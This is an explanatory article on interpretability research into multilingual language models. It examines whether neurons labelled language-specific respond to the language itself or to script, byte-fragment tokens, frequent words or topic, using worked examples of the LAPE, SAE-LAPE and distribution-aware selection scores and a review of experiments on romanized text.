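# Do language-specific neurons track language, or script, tokens, frequency and topic?

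## What a language-specific neuron is, and what else it might be responding to

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages to predict how a text continues, using the same set of internal numbers for all of them. Since 2024, researchers have reported that a small share of the neurons in such models are active mainly when the text is in one particular language. They call these language-specific neurons, for example French neurons or Hindi neurons. The name implies that the neurons respond to the language itself. But Hindi text also differs from English text in its letters, in the pieces it is split into for the model, and often in its topics. Any of these could be a confound, meaning a property that varies together with language in the data and could explain the neuron's behaviour instead.

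### Tokens, scripts, neurons and features

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character, or part of a character. Tokens can be smaller than a character because computers store characters as bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a letter of Devanagari, the script normally used for Hindi, three. When the vocabulary has no entry for a character, many tokenizers split it into its bytes, so the model receives one letter as two or three tokens, called byte fragments. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of the Arabic letter ث, which its model received as two one-byte tokens.

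Devanagari is a script, or writing system, like Latin and Cyrillic. Scripts and languages do not correspond one to one. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari, and many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones. Rewriting text from another script in Latin letters is called romanization.

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector x by a matrix and puts each result through a simple non-linear function f. Each element of the list that comes out is a neuron, and its value for the current token is its activation:

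a = f(w · x)

Here w is the column of the matrix that holds the neuron's learned weights, so the activation is high when x points in roughly the direction of w. A second matrix turns the activations into a change to the token's vector. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, define a neuron this way and treat it as active when its activation is above zero. By their count, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 has about 352,000 neurons and the 70-billion-parameter version has 2.29 million.

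Single neurons are awkward things to study, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. Their remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In this formula, x is the layer's list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that direction at the current token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the sum of the f values, so that only a few are nonzero at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature. There can be far more features than neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features.

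*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron or an SAE feature a "unit", and calls it a "language-associated unit" if a selection score has assigned it to a language. This wording is useful because it leaves open what the unit responds to.

### The claim of 2024

Three research groups made the claim in the same year. Tang and colleagues ran several models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages. For each neuron, they recorded the share of a language's tokens on which it was active, which they called its activation probability. They kept the 1 percent of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on one or two languages, according to a score they named Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE). In the largest LLaMA-2, this left about 23,000 neurons. When they set the Chinese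 neurons to zero, GPT-4's grade for the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, while zeroing random neurons left it at 4.18. When they instead raised the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 percent.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, searched for neurons whose average activation over a text best predicts whether the text is in a given language. They selected 2,000 neurons for each of six languages. In XGLM-564M, the small model for which they tabulate the overlap, any two languages shared under 5 percent of these neurons. They then had the models generate text from an empty prompt with the neurons fixed at values typical of the target language. XGLM-564M wrote none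 of 100 texts in German before this intervention and 95 after it. The intervention had less effect on Llama-2 7B, where the share of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages, rose from 14.5 to 35.7 percent.

*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as any row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as feed-forward parts. Deactivating about 0.13 percent of these neurons in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2, cut its average summarization score across four languages from 26.6 to 0.37. Deactivating an equal number of random neurons made no difference.

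The models are old, but researchers still use the idea. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the 2024 scores for leaving out negative activations and proposes a replacement, but it still sorts neurons by language or language group.

In 2024, Kojima and colleagues searched for language-specific neurons but left out the model's input and output layers, because those obviously consist of language-specific characters and word pieces. The neurons they found were mostly in the first and last few layers, next to the excluded ones, and Tang and colleagues found much the same in LLaMA-2 that year. One would expect neurons for letters and word pieces to be there, but also neurons for languages if the model translates its input into some shared form in the early layers and back again in the late ones. Both groups interpret their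 results in this second way.

The other detail comes from a single sample of text. Tang and colleagues set the largest LLaMA-2's neurons for Simplified Chinese to zero and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe the view from the summit of Everest. The reply mixed English with Chinese in Traditional characters. Simplified and Traditional characters are two ways of writing the same language, so in this reply at least, part of what the model lost was the use of Simplified characters.

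### Five hypotheses about one Hindi neuron

A search of this kind might apply the label "Hindi" to a neuron that is active on 60 percent of the tokens in Hindi Wikipedia and 1 percent of those in English Wikipedia. Using a single neuron simplifies the example. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) counts 781 Hindi neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports no single neuron that controls the output language by itself. At least five things could make a neuron this much more active on the Hindi text than on the English.

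The neuron may track Hindi. The model receives only tokens, so even a true Hindi neuron must get its evidence from letters and word pieces. Unlike a neuron that tracks script, it would stay active when Hindi is written in a different script. It could also be active on a numeral or a comma in the middle of a Hindi sentence, since attention has already brought in context from earlier tokens.

The neuron may track Devanagari letters, regardless of the language written in them. Bricken and colleagues found a unit of this type for another script, an SAE feature that responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, all of which use Arabic script. Text in that script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. They checked the feature against the script and named it accordingly. A search that compared only Arabic with English could have labelled the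 same feature "Arabic", and its data would not have contradicted the label.

A language-specific neuron may track byte fragments. In UTF-8, every character in the basic Devanagari block starts with the same byte, and the second byte takes one of only two values. If the tokenizer splits Hindi characters into byte fragments, a neuron that responds to tokens containing those bytes would be active throughout Hindi text. The Arabic case shows that units can be this specific. When a letter was split into two tokens, the Arabic-script feature was typically active only on the second, while another feature was active on the first.

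The neuron may track a few frequent tokens that appear in nearly every Hindi article, such as है ("is"), के ("of"), में ("in") and the vertical stroke that ends a sentence. A few whole words would hardly make up 60 percent of all tokens, so this hypothesis works for this neuron only if the tokenizer splits words into small pieces that recur often. For a neuron with a lower activation probability, the hypothesis doesn't require such a tokenizer.

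A neuron that seems specific to Hindi may instead track the topics common in Hindi texts. Hindi Wikipedia articles are more often about Indian districts, films and epics than English ones are. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) gives this idea some support. It classes an average of 56.7 percent of its culture-specific neurons as purely cultural, and the others overlap with language-specific neurons.

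Ordinary Hindi and English text cannot decide between these, because all five properties change at once. The Hindi articles are in Hindi, in Devanagari, full of Devanagari bytes and Hindi function words, and on Indian subjects; the English articles are none of this. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only in so far as it is more probable under the one than under the other. For language and script, say, the ratio is

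P(60% and 1% | language) / P(60% and 1% | script) ≈ 1

so the observation leaves the matter where it was. A larger corpus does not help, because 100 million tokens give a more exact value for the 60 percent and the same five explanations of it.

Testing more languages helps to separate language from script if some of them share a script. Five of the seven languages that Tang and colleagues used are written in Latin script. A neuron that is active for French but not for Spanish cannot be tracking Latin letters as such, so script alone cannot account for every language-associated neuron. Such a neuron could still be tracking accented letters or common word pieces, which differ between the two languages. If Hindi is the only language in the sample written in Devanagari, a neuron that is active only for Hindi could be tracking either the language or the script.

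### Three inputs that pull the hypotheses apart

Telling the five properties apart requires text in which some of them change while others stay the same. Three examples are the same Hindi articles in Latin letters, a Marathi translation of them in Devanagari, and Hindi text in Devanagari on a subject the original corpus hardly covered, such as Norwegian ski races.

| If the neuron tracks | Romanized Hindi | Marathi in Devanagari | Hindi on an unfamiliar topic |
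|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | active | inactive | active |
| Devanagari letters | inactive | active | active |
| Byte fragments | inactive | active where the tokenizer produces the same fragments | active where the tokenizer produces the same fragments |
| A few frequent Hindi tokens | inactive | active only on tokens that both languages use | active |
| Topics of the Hindi corpus | active | active | inactive |

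Only a neuron that tracks Hindi should show the pattern in the top row. The other rows are harder to tell apart. Romanization changes the tokens along with the letters (है becomes "hai"), so a neuron that stops responding to romanized text may have been tracking letters, byte fragments or frequent tokens. Marathi helps to identify neurons that track frequent tokens, because its most common words mostly differ from Hindi's. For example, "is" is आहे rather than है, and "and" is आणि rather than और. A few short forms occur in both languages, such as की, which means "of" in Hindi and "that" in Marathi. Neurons that track letters and neurons that track byte fragments should respond in nearly the same way to all three inputs. Separating them takes a comparison within Devanagari text, between words that the tokenizer keeps whole and words that it breaks into bytes.

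The predictions also depend on assumptions about the model. A Hindi neuron should be active on romanized Hindi only if the model processes that text as Hindi. If the model cannot interpret romanized Hindi, an inactive neuron is not evidence against the language hypothesis. Activity on Marathi may not be evidence against it either, because Marathi is closely related to Hindi and a model that has seen little Marathi may process it as slightly odd Hindi. The topic hypothesis's predictions hold only if the model can identify the topic of the romanized Hindi and Marathi texts.

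Real results will also be less clear-cut than "active" or "inactive". A neuron's activation probability might fall from 60 to 25 percent, which would suggest that the neuron responds to more than one of the five properties. And since a model has hundreds of Hindi neurons, different ones may well track different properties.

### Why the label matters

When people use these neurons to explain how a model works, their explanation depends largely on whether the label "language-specific" is accurate. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about three quarters of each language's set. They interpret such overlaps as a sign of linguistic proximity, and possibly of similar spelling. These are different accounts of what the model has learned, and the 290 shared neurons are consistent with both.

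Labels also tend to fail on text unlike the examples that suggested them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines descriptions of SAE features written by language models. One human annotator found that 92 percent of the labels at least partly fitted the examples that activated the feature most strongly, but labels that fitted those examples were an unreliable guide to how the feature responded to other inputs. The same doubt applies to the label "Hindi" for a neuron identified from Devanagari Wikipedia text.

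Others use the neurons to steer a model, which means changing activations while it generates text. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering methods in 32 languages on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its score combines the share of outputs in the target language, as judged by an automatic language identifier, with the relevance of the answers. Steering with neurons selected by LAPE scores 93.2 out of 100 for Hindi and 80.1 on average. But a high score does not show that the neurons are specific to a language. Neurons that only make Devanagari tokens more likely could also score well for Hindi, because a model that has seen far more Hindi than Marathi will most likely continue in Hindi once an answer has begun in Devanagari.

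The label can also shape the method. In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim to make Hindi the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. They rank SAE features partly by how much a small push on each one raises the probability of Hindi tokens, and they identify those tokens partly by script. A feature that merely promotes Devanagari would score well on that measure, so Saha and colleagues call for transliteration controls to rule out such shortcuts. A control that only switches on Devanagari would be of little use to someone who types Hindi in Latin letters and wants a reply in the same form.

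## How neurons are selected as language-specific

A neuron gets the label "Hindi" from a selection procedure that compares its activity on Hindi text with its activity on text in other languages. Researchers use several such procedures, which can select largely different neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied LAPE and a new method to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same seven languages. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method assigned 2,972 to single languages, but only 989 neurons were in both sets. None of these procedures takes script, tokens or topic as an input. They work on text sorted by language, so they can expose one of these confounds only if the chosen languages and texts vary it.

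### LAPE step by step

LAPE starts from a count. For each neuron and each language k, Tang and colleagues compute the activation probability, where a is the neuron's activation:

p_k = (tokens of language k with a > 0) / (all tokens of language k)

They then divide each of these probabilities by the sum over all L languages, so that the results add up to 1:

q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_L)

The score is the entropy of these shares:

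LAPE = −(q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2 + … + q_L ln q_L)

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread, and its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. A neuron that is active for only one language has an entropy of 0. A neuron that is equally active for two languages and inactive for the rest has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The maximum for L languages is ln L, when the neuron is equally active for all of them. For seven languages, that is 1.95 nats.

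Dividing by the sum discards the neuron's overall level of activity. A neuron that is active on 60 percent of Hindi tokens and 2 percent of English tokens has the same entropy as one that is active on 0.06 percent and 0.002 percent, so a filter has to remove neurons that are rarely active. Tang and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, across all neurons and languages. In LLaMA-2 70B the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens of at least one language.

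Tang and colleagues keep the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and assign each one to every language for which its activation probability exceeds a threshold. They describe applying the threshold after the 1 percent cut, while Verma and colleagues and Gurgurov and colleagues apply it before. Tang and colleagues probably also applied it before the cut, since the 23,000 neurons they report are a full 1 percent of the model's 2.29 million.

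Many neurons receive more than one label this way. The counts for the seven languages in LLaMA-2 70B add up to about 34,500, or one and a half labels per neuron. English has 836 neurons, while each of the other six languages has between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data. Another possible reason, based on the distribution-aware method, involves the cutoff at zero.

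The 1 percent is a fixed quota. Even if every neuron in a model were about equally active in all languages, LAPE would still return the ones with the lowest entropy. The number of neurons it finds is therefore not evidence that a model has language-specific neurons. That evidence has to come from how low the entropies are, or from what happens when someone intervenes on the neurons.

### One Devanagari neuron under four sets of languages

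Tang and colleagues note among their limitations that the method is relative to the languages present. An invented example shows how much can hang on this. Suppose a neuron responds to Devanagari letters in any language. It is active on 1 percent of English tokens, 1 percent of French tokens and 30 percent of Hindi tokens. The three probabilities add up to 0.32, so the shares are 0.031, 0.031 and 0.938, and the entropy is

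−(2 × 0.031 ln 0.031 + 0.938 ln 0.938) ≈ 0.28

This is about a quarter of the maximum for three languages. The neuron looks highly selective, and the only label it could get is "Hindi".

Adding Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, with an activation probability of 0.28 changes the shares to 0.017, 0.017, 0.500 and 0.467 and raises the entropy to 0.84. Only a small part of this rise comes from having a fourth language, since adding German instead, with an activation probability of 0.01, would have raised the entropy only to 0.40.

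| Languages compared | Entropy (nats) | Maximum | Label suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, French, Hindi | 0.28 | 1.10 | Hindi |
| English, French, Marathi | 0.29 | 1.10 | Marathi |
| English, French, German, Hindi | 0.40 | 1.39 | Hindi |
| English, French, Hindi, Marathi | 0.84 | 1.39 | Hindi and Marathi, or none |

The neuron and what it responds to are the same in every row. An activation probability of 0.30 would fall below the 0.515 threshold in LLaMA-2 70B, but doubling all the probabilities would raise Hindi to 0.60 and Marathi to 0.56 without changing the entropies. If the language set includes both, the neuron gets two labels if an entropy of 0.84 still falls within the lowest 1 percent, and otherwise it is not selected.

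Adding Marathi changes the example neuron's score just as much under a later version of the score. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed subtracting a multiple of a neuron's highest activation probability from its entropy, to favour neurons that are strongly active in at least one language. With the multiplier of 0.341 that *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* gives for Llama-3.1-8B, the example neuron scores 0.17 without Marathi and 0.74 with it.

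Comparing more languages can show that neurons selected for one language are shared with a related one. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages, several of them closely related. They found neurons that Swedish shares with Danish, and 250 that Dutch shares with Afrikaans, about three quarters of the Dutch set. Without Afrikaans in the comparison, most of these 250 would probably have been classed as specific to Dutch.

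They also found more neurons for languages in non-Latin scripts, with 1,492 for Tibetan and 781 for Hindi, and suggest that complex orthographies need dedicated neurons. That may be true, but Tibetan was the only language in the set written in Tibetan script, so any neuron that responds to its letters would have very low entropy and count as Tibetan-specific.

### Neurons as classifiers

Kojima and colleagues look for neurons whose average output over a text predicts the text's language, using 500 texts in each of six languages. To score a neuron for French, they rank all 3,000 texts by the neuron's average output and compute the average precision. Precision is the share of French texts among those above a given cutoff, and recall is the share of all French texts that are above it. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff changes.

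A neuron whose output is higher on every French text than on any other text has an average precision of 1. If its output is unrelated to whether a text is French, its average precision is about 0.17, the share of French texts in the sample. If its output is lower on every French text than on any other text, its average precision is about 0.09. Kojima and colleagues select the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron whose output drops on French text also carries information about French.

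Experimental results support including the lowest-ranked neurons. Holding only the 1,000 lowest-ranked Chinese neurons at fixed values led a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters to write Chinese in 89 of 100 texts, compared with 1 of 100 for the 1,000 highest-ranked.

This score also depends on the set of languages. The Devanagari neuron would separate Hindi from English and French perfectly, with an average precision of 1. If we add as many Marathi texts as Hindi ones, and the neuron's output is just as high on them, the two languages mix at the top of the ranking and the average precision falls to about 0.5. Because the score compares one language with all the others, a neuron that is equally active for two languages scores low for both. The small overlap between languages that Kojima and colleagues report is therefore partly a product of the method. LAPE allows more shared neurons,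 since a neuron that is active for only two languages can still have a low entropy.

Averaging over tokens also hides how a neuron's activity is spread across a text. A neuron with an output of 10 on every tenth token and 0 on the others has the same average as a neuron with a constant output of 1. The first might be responding to a single frequent word and the second to the language as a whole. Kojima and colleagues chose the average over the maximum to find neurons that are active throughout a text, but the average doesn't guarantee that they are.

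### SAE-LAPE

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapts LAPE to SAE features as SAE-LAPE. It computes activation probabilities and entropy as before, over 15 languages. LAPE's 95th-percentile threshold would be of little use, however, because SAE features are rarely active. The paper's autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B have about 131,000 features per layer, of which at most 32 are active on any token. The average feature is therefore active on less than 0.03 percent of tokens, and the 95th percentile of activation probability cannot be higher than about half a percent.

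They replace it with two fixed requirements. In at least one language, a feature must be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples, which are mostly single sentences or sentence pairs. They then assign the feature to every language in which its activation probability is at least half of its highest probability in any language. A feature assigned to only one language counts as language-specific, as 540 of about two million features did.

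The rule of one half is easier to satisfy than it sounds. A feature that is active on 20 percent of Hindi tokens and 9 percent of the tokens in each of the other 14 languages would count as specific to Hindi, although its entropy of 2.68 nats is close to the maximum of 2.71. The result also depends on the chosen ratio, which is 0.5 for Andrylie and colleagues and 0.8 for Verma and colleagues. A feature with an activation probability of 0.30 for Hindi and 0.20 for Marathi would belong to both languages at 0.5 but only to Hindi at 0.8. The Devanagari unit in the example, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, would count as shared at either ratio.

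As a check, Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of new texts by counting how many of each language's selected features were active. This worked nearly as well as fastText, a standard language identifier, so the features still distinguish the languages in text from another source. The result doesn't show what the features respond to, because letters and common word pieces, which fastText can also use, are enough to tell these 15 languages apart.

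### Whole distributions, and the missing English neurons

LAPE and SAE-LAPE reduce an activation to a yes or no: above zero or not. The method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* keeps the values. It takes 100,000 Wikipedia tokens per language and builds a histogram of the neuron's activations for each language, with 400 bins. It then compares every two languages by their overlap coefficient, which is the area that lies under both curves:

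S(k, k′) = ∫ min(h_k(v), h_k′(v)) dv

Here h_k(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no values in common.

The next step sorts the languages into two groups using single-linkage clustering. For each of the 63 ways to split seven languages, the method finds the two most similar languages on opposite sides, then chooses the split where that pair is least similar. The smaller group, which may hold one language or several, becomes the neuron's label. Most neurons labeled with Chinese are also labeled with other languages, above all Japanese. The method keeps the neuron only if the highest overlap between the groups is below a threshold, which the main experiments set at the lowest 1 percent of overlap values.

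Given English, French, German, Hindi and Marathi, this method would label the Devanagari neuron "Hindi and Marathi", which is as accurate as a list of languages can be. But the method uses the smaller group of languages as the label even when the neuron is active for the larger group. Given English, Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, it would label the same neuron "English", although the neuron is active for the other three languages, which are written in Devanagari.

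Something similar happens with real English neurons, which explains why LAPE finds so few. The models tested use the SiLU activation function, which turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, never below about −0.28. Most of the English neurons that the new method finds in Llama-3.1-8B have activations near or below zero on English text and clearly positive activations on the other six languages. The mean activation on English text is negative for 70 percent of the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 72 percent in SmolLM3-3B and 63 percent in Qwen3-4B. For the other languages, the figure is never above 9 percent.

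A criterion based on positive activations cannot identify a neuron as English-specific if the neuron is active less often on English than on the other languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 percent of English tokens and 70 percent of the tokens in each of the other six languages. Its entropy is 1.86 nats, close to the maximum of 1.95, because most of its activity is spread evenly over those six languages. LAPE would therefore discard it as a general neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English, and the new method assigned 188.

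*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* presents this as a blind spot of earlier work, including that of Kojima and colleagues. The criticism doesn't fully apply to their method, because average precision uses the neuron's actual output. A neuron whose output falls on English and rises on other languages would be among the lowest-ranked for English, and they deliberately kept the lowest-ranked neurons.

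"English neuron" may not be a good name for it, since "everything but English" would describe its activity just as well. The neuron can't be tracking Latin letters themselves, because four of the other six languages also use Latin script. It could still be tracking word fragments. Tokenizers built mainly on English text leave most English words whole and split more of the words in other languages, so a neuron that is active on pieces of words would also have low activity on English and high activity on the rest.

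The result of LAPE also depends on where in the model it reads activations. In recent models, the feed-forward part multiplies each neuron's activation by another number. Before this multiplication, about 25 percent of activations in Llama-3.1-8B are above zero, and the share varies between languages. Afterward, the share is almost exactly 50 percent in every layer. Activation probabilities then hardly differ between languages, so their entropy barely distinguishes one neuron from another. The overlap coefficient does not depend on the sign of the activation, and the new method loses much less when it reads activations after the multiplication.

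### Which confounds the comparison could expose

Selection can separate a language from its script only if another language in the sample uses the same script. Of the 15 languages that Andrylie and colleagues used, Russian and Bulgarian are both written in Cyrillic. A feature that responds to Cyrillic letters would be active for both, so the rule of one half would remove it from the language-specific set. Hindi, Thai and Korean share their scripts with no other language in the sample, so a feature that responds to Devanagari letters would be counted as specific to Hindi. The evidence for language-specific features is therefore stronger for Russian than for Hindi, though a feature that responds to a letter such as ы, which Russian uses and Bulgarian does not, would still be counted as specific to Russian.

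Verma and colleagues include languages that share a script (Hindi and Marathi, Russian and Bulgarian), but Bengali, Urdu and Korean are each the only language in the set with their script. They use LAPE and SAE-LAPE only to find candidates, and say they do not treat low entropy alone as evidence of abstract linguistic control.

The scores differ in how they treat a neuron that responds to a script shared by two languages. LAPE, SAE-LAPE and the distribution-aware method can assign the neuron to both languages, which at least gives a reason to ask what the languages have in common. Average precision gives it a middling value for both, so it goes unnoticed. None of the scores distinguish shared letters from shared vocabulary or grammar.

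Tokens are harder to separate from language, because all of these studies except Verma and colleagues' use each language only in its ordinary spelling, so the tokens change whenever the language does. Verma and colleagues also ran their selection on romanized text. The scores can still limit how narrow a neuron's response may be. LAPE's threshold is about half of all tokens, so a neuron that responds only to a handful of whole words would fail. SAE-LAPE's threshold is only 10 percent of tokens, which common function words and punctuation can supply, and Andrylie and colleagues find that features in the first layers respond largely to these.

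The overlap coefficient is stricter. If a neuron's activations on Hindi text differ from those on English text for only a fifth of tokens, the two distributions still overlap by at least 0.8, so a low overlap threshold would exclude the neuron. A neuron that responds to byte fragments could pass all of these tests in a language whose words the tokenizer mostly breaks into bytes.

Whether a selection method can separate language from topic depends on the text it uses. Tang and colleagues select neurons on Wikipedia, as does *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*. Each language has its own Wikipedia articles, so neither method can separate a language from its usual topics. Kojima and colleagues sample from two collections of translated sentences, FLORES-200 and PAWS-X, which gives all six languages roughly the same mix of topics. A neuron that responds to a topic would then activate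 about equally often in each language, so its average precision would be low.

Andrylie and colleagues also used translated sentences, though not the same collections for every language. They still report a Thai feature for the word "Thailand", a Portuguese one for "Brazil" and a Hindi one for "Pakistan". To be selected, the Thai feature had to be active in 98 percent of Thai sentences, most of which presumably do not mention the country. The descriptions probably come from the examples on which a feature is most strongly active, whereas the selection counts any activation above zero. The feature may therefore peak on "Thailand" but have been selected because it is weakly active on most other Thai text.

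## Writing the same language in Latin letters

Romanizing a Hindi text changes its script but not its language. If the neurons selected for Hindi track the language, repeating the selection on romanized Hindi should find the same ones. Verma and colleagues (ACL 2026) did this and found largely different neurons. They conclude that the selected neurons mainly encode script. But romanization changes more than the script, and part of the difference may come from the selection procedure.

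### Eleven languages in three versions

Verma and colleagues took their texts from a part of FLORES+, a parallel corpus, that has 997 sentences per language. Two of their eleven languages, English and Spanish, use Latin script. The other nine are Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. Verma and colleagues romanized the texts with the transliterator in ICU, a widely used software library, which replaces characters according to fixed rules. One romanized version keeps diacritics, the marks above and below letters, and the other drops them. For example, the Hindi word में ("in") becomes mēṁ in the first version and mem in the second.

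They then ran the whole selection three times, once on each version of the corpus, with LAPE for neurons and SAE-LAPE for SAE features. By this description, all eleven languages were in Latin letters in the two romanized runs. Each run produced a list of units for every language. To compare two lists A and B, they computed the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The numerator counts the units on both lists, and the denominator counts the units on at least one. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and lists with nothing in common have a similarity of 0. Two lists of 100 units that share 46 have a similarity of only 0.30, and two that share 20 have a similarity of only 0.11.

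Most of the experiments use Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, two small models from Meta and Google. The main comparisons also cover Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

### Little overlap with native text, almost none with English

The lists of neurons from native and romanized text typically had a similarity below 0.3, as did the lists of SAE features. Only Spanish had a higher similarity, and romanization hardly changes Spanish text. Verma and colleagues report an overlap of about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B, which means that lists of equal length would share about a fifth of their units.

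In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at about 0.3 near layer 9 of 16, while the overlap for SAE features stayed low in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was somewhat higher in the middle layers than elsewhere for both neurons and SAE features.

The lists from romanized text had almost nothing in common with the English lists. Verma and colleagues infer that the models do not treat romanized text as English, and that it occupies its own region of the models' internal space. The near-zero overlap is weak evidence for this, because the selection score makes low overlap likely whether or not they are right. A neuron that responds to Latin letters would be active for all eleven languages in a romanized run, so its entropy would be close to the maximum and LAPE would discard it. The lists therefore leave out the neurons that romanized Hindi and English would most plausibly share.

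LAPE also tends to find few English neurons, which limits the similarity further. With Tang and colleagues' counts for LLaMA-2 70B, the similarity could not exceed 0.17 even if every English neuron were also on another language's list.

### The units that appear on both lists

A minority of units appeared on both the native-script and the romanized list for the same language. These are the best candidates for units that track the language, since Devanagari letters and tokens cannot explain why a unit is active on romanized Hindi. Topic cannot explain their selection either, because FLORES+ has the same sentences in every language.

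Verma and colleagues tested whether these units carry more information about linguistic typology, meaning the properties by which linguists classify languages. They took the properties from lang2vec, a database that covers language families, syntax and sound systems, among other things. For each unit, they tried to predict each property from a single number, the unit's average activation on a language:

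y_k = βx_k + ε_k

Here x_k is the unit's average activation on language k, y_k is the value of the property, and ε_k is the error. For the property "belongs to the Slavic family", for example, y_k would be 1 for Russian and Bulgarian and 0 for the others. They fitted β on four fifths of the languages and tested the prediction on the remaining fifth, then repeated this until every language had been tested. The score is R², the share of the variation in the property that the prediction accounts for. They kept each unit's best score within each group of properties and averaged these scores over the units.

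Units on both lists scored highest. In Llama-3.2-1B, this held for both neurons and SAE features on language family, syntax and phonology. Gemma-2-2B showed the same order, although the differences were small for its neurons.

Script is a possible confound here too. Russian and Bulgarian share an alphabet as well as a family, so a neuron that responds to Cyrillic letters would predict "Slavic" very well. But such a neuron should be on the native list only, so it would raise the scores of native-only units. Those units had lower scores, so this confound can't explain the result.

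Another possible explanation is that units on both lists, having passed two selections, may be the most selective ones, whatever they respond to. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives an example of this effect by comparing neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that both LAPE and a second method selected with neurons that only one of them selected. To measure how specific the neurons are to a language, it replaces their activations with average values from the other languages. For neurons that both methods selected, this harmed the model's predictions in the target language 203 times as much as in other languages. The ratio was 5 for neurons that only LAPE selected and 75 for those that only the second method selected.

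This effect alone probably doesn't account for the probing result. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the word order instead of changing the script, units that passed both selections had no advantage in typological information. The advantage seems specific to units that are still selected after a change of script. However, there are so few languages that each test group contains only a handful, and the best of many noisy scores will tend to look high.

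### What else changes with the letters

Romanization replaces the tokens along with the letters, so a neuron that responds to the token for है would be on the native list only, as would one that responds to Devanagari letters. The new tokens also differ in frequency from the old ones. For example, the romanized form, hai, is also the Vietnamese word for "two" and the Italian for "you have", so its frequency in the model's training data is largely unrelated to that of है.

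Romanization also changes the number of tokens. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) trained models on romanized text and found that romanization improves fertility, meaning that the tokenizer needs fewer tokens for the same text, for segmental scripts, whose signs stand for individual sounds. With Llama's tokenizer, the number of tokens could rise or fall, since letters such as ṁ are rare.

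A change in the number of tokens can affect the selection of SAE features even if each token has the same effect as before. SAE-LAPE requires a feature to be active at least once in 98 percent of a language's sentences. Suppose a feature is active on 12 percent of tokens, at random. The share of sentences in which it is active is then

1 − 0.88³⁰ ≈ 0.978 for sentences of 30 tokens

1 − 0.88⁴⁵ ≈ 0.997 for sentences of 45 tokens

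The feature narrowly fails in the first case and passes in the second. Real features are not active at random, but a new spelling could still move those near the threshold on or off the list by making token sequences longer or shorter.

Romanized text may also be unfamiliar to the model. ICU writes the Hindi name for India, भारत, as bhārata, whereas Hindi speakers usually type "bharat". Removing the diacritics from romanized Chinese removes the tones, so many different words end up with the same spelling. Urdu script leaves out most short vowels, and a letter-by-letter conversion can't restore them. For Japanese, ICU's general conversion to Latin gives Chinese characters their Mandarin readings. If Verma and colleagues used that conversion, their romanized Japanese mixes Japanese grammatical endings with Mandarin syllables. Languages ordinarily written in two scripts, such as Serbian, avoid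 this problem. Verma and colleagues mention the Dakshina dataset of South Asian languages, which has more natural romanization, as a supplement, but they report no results from it.

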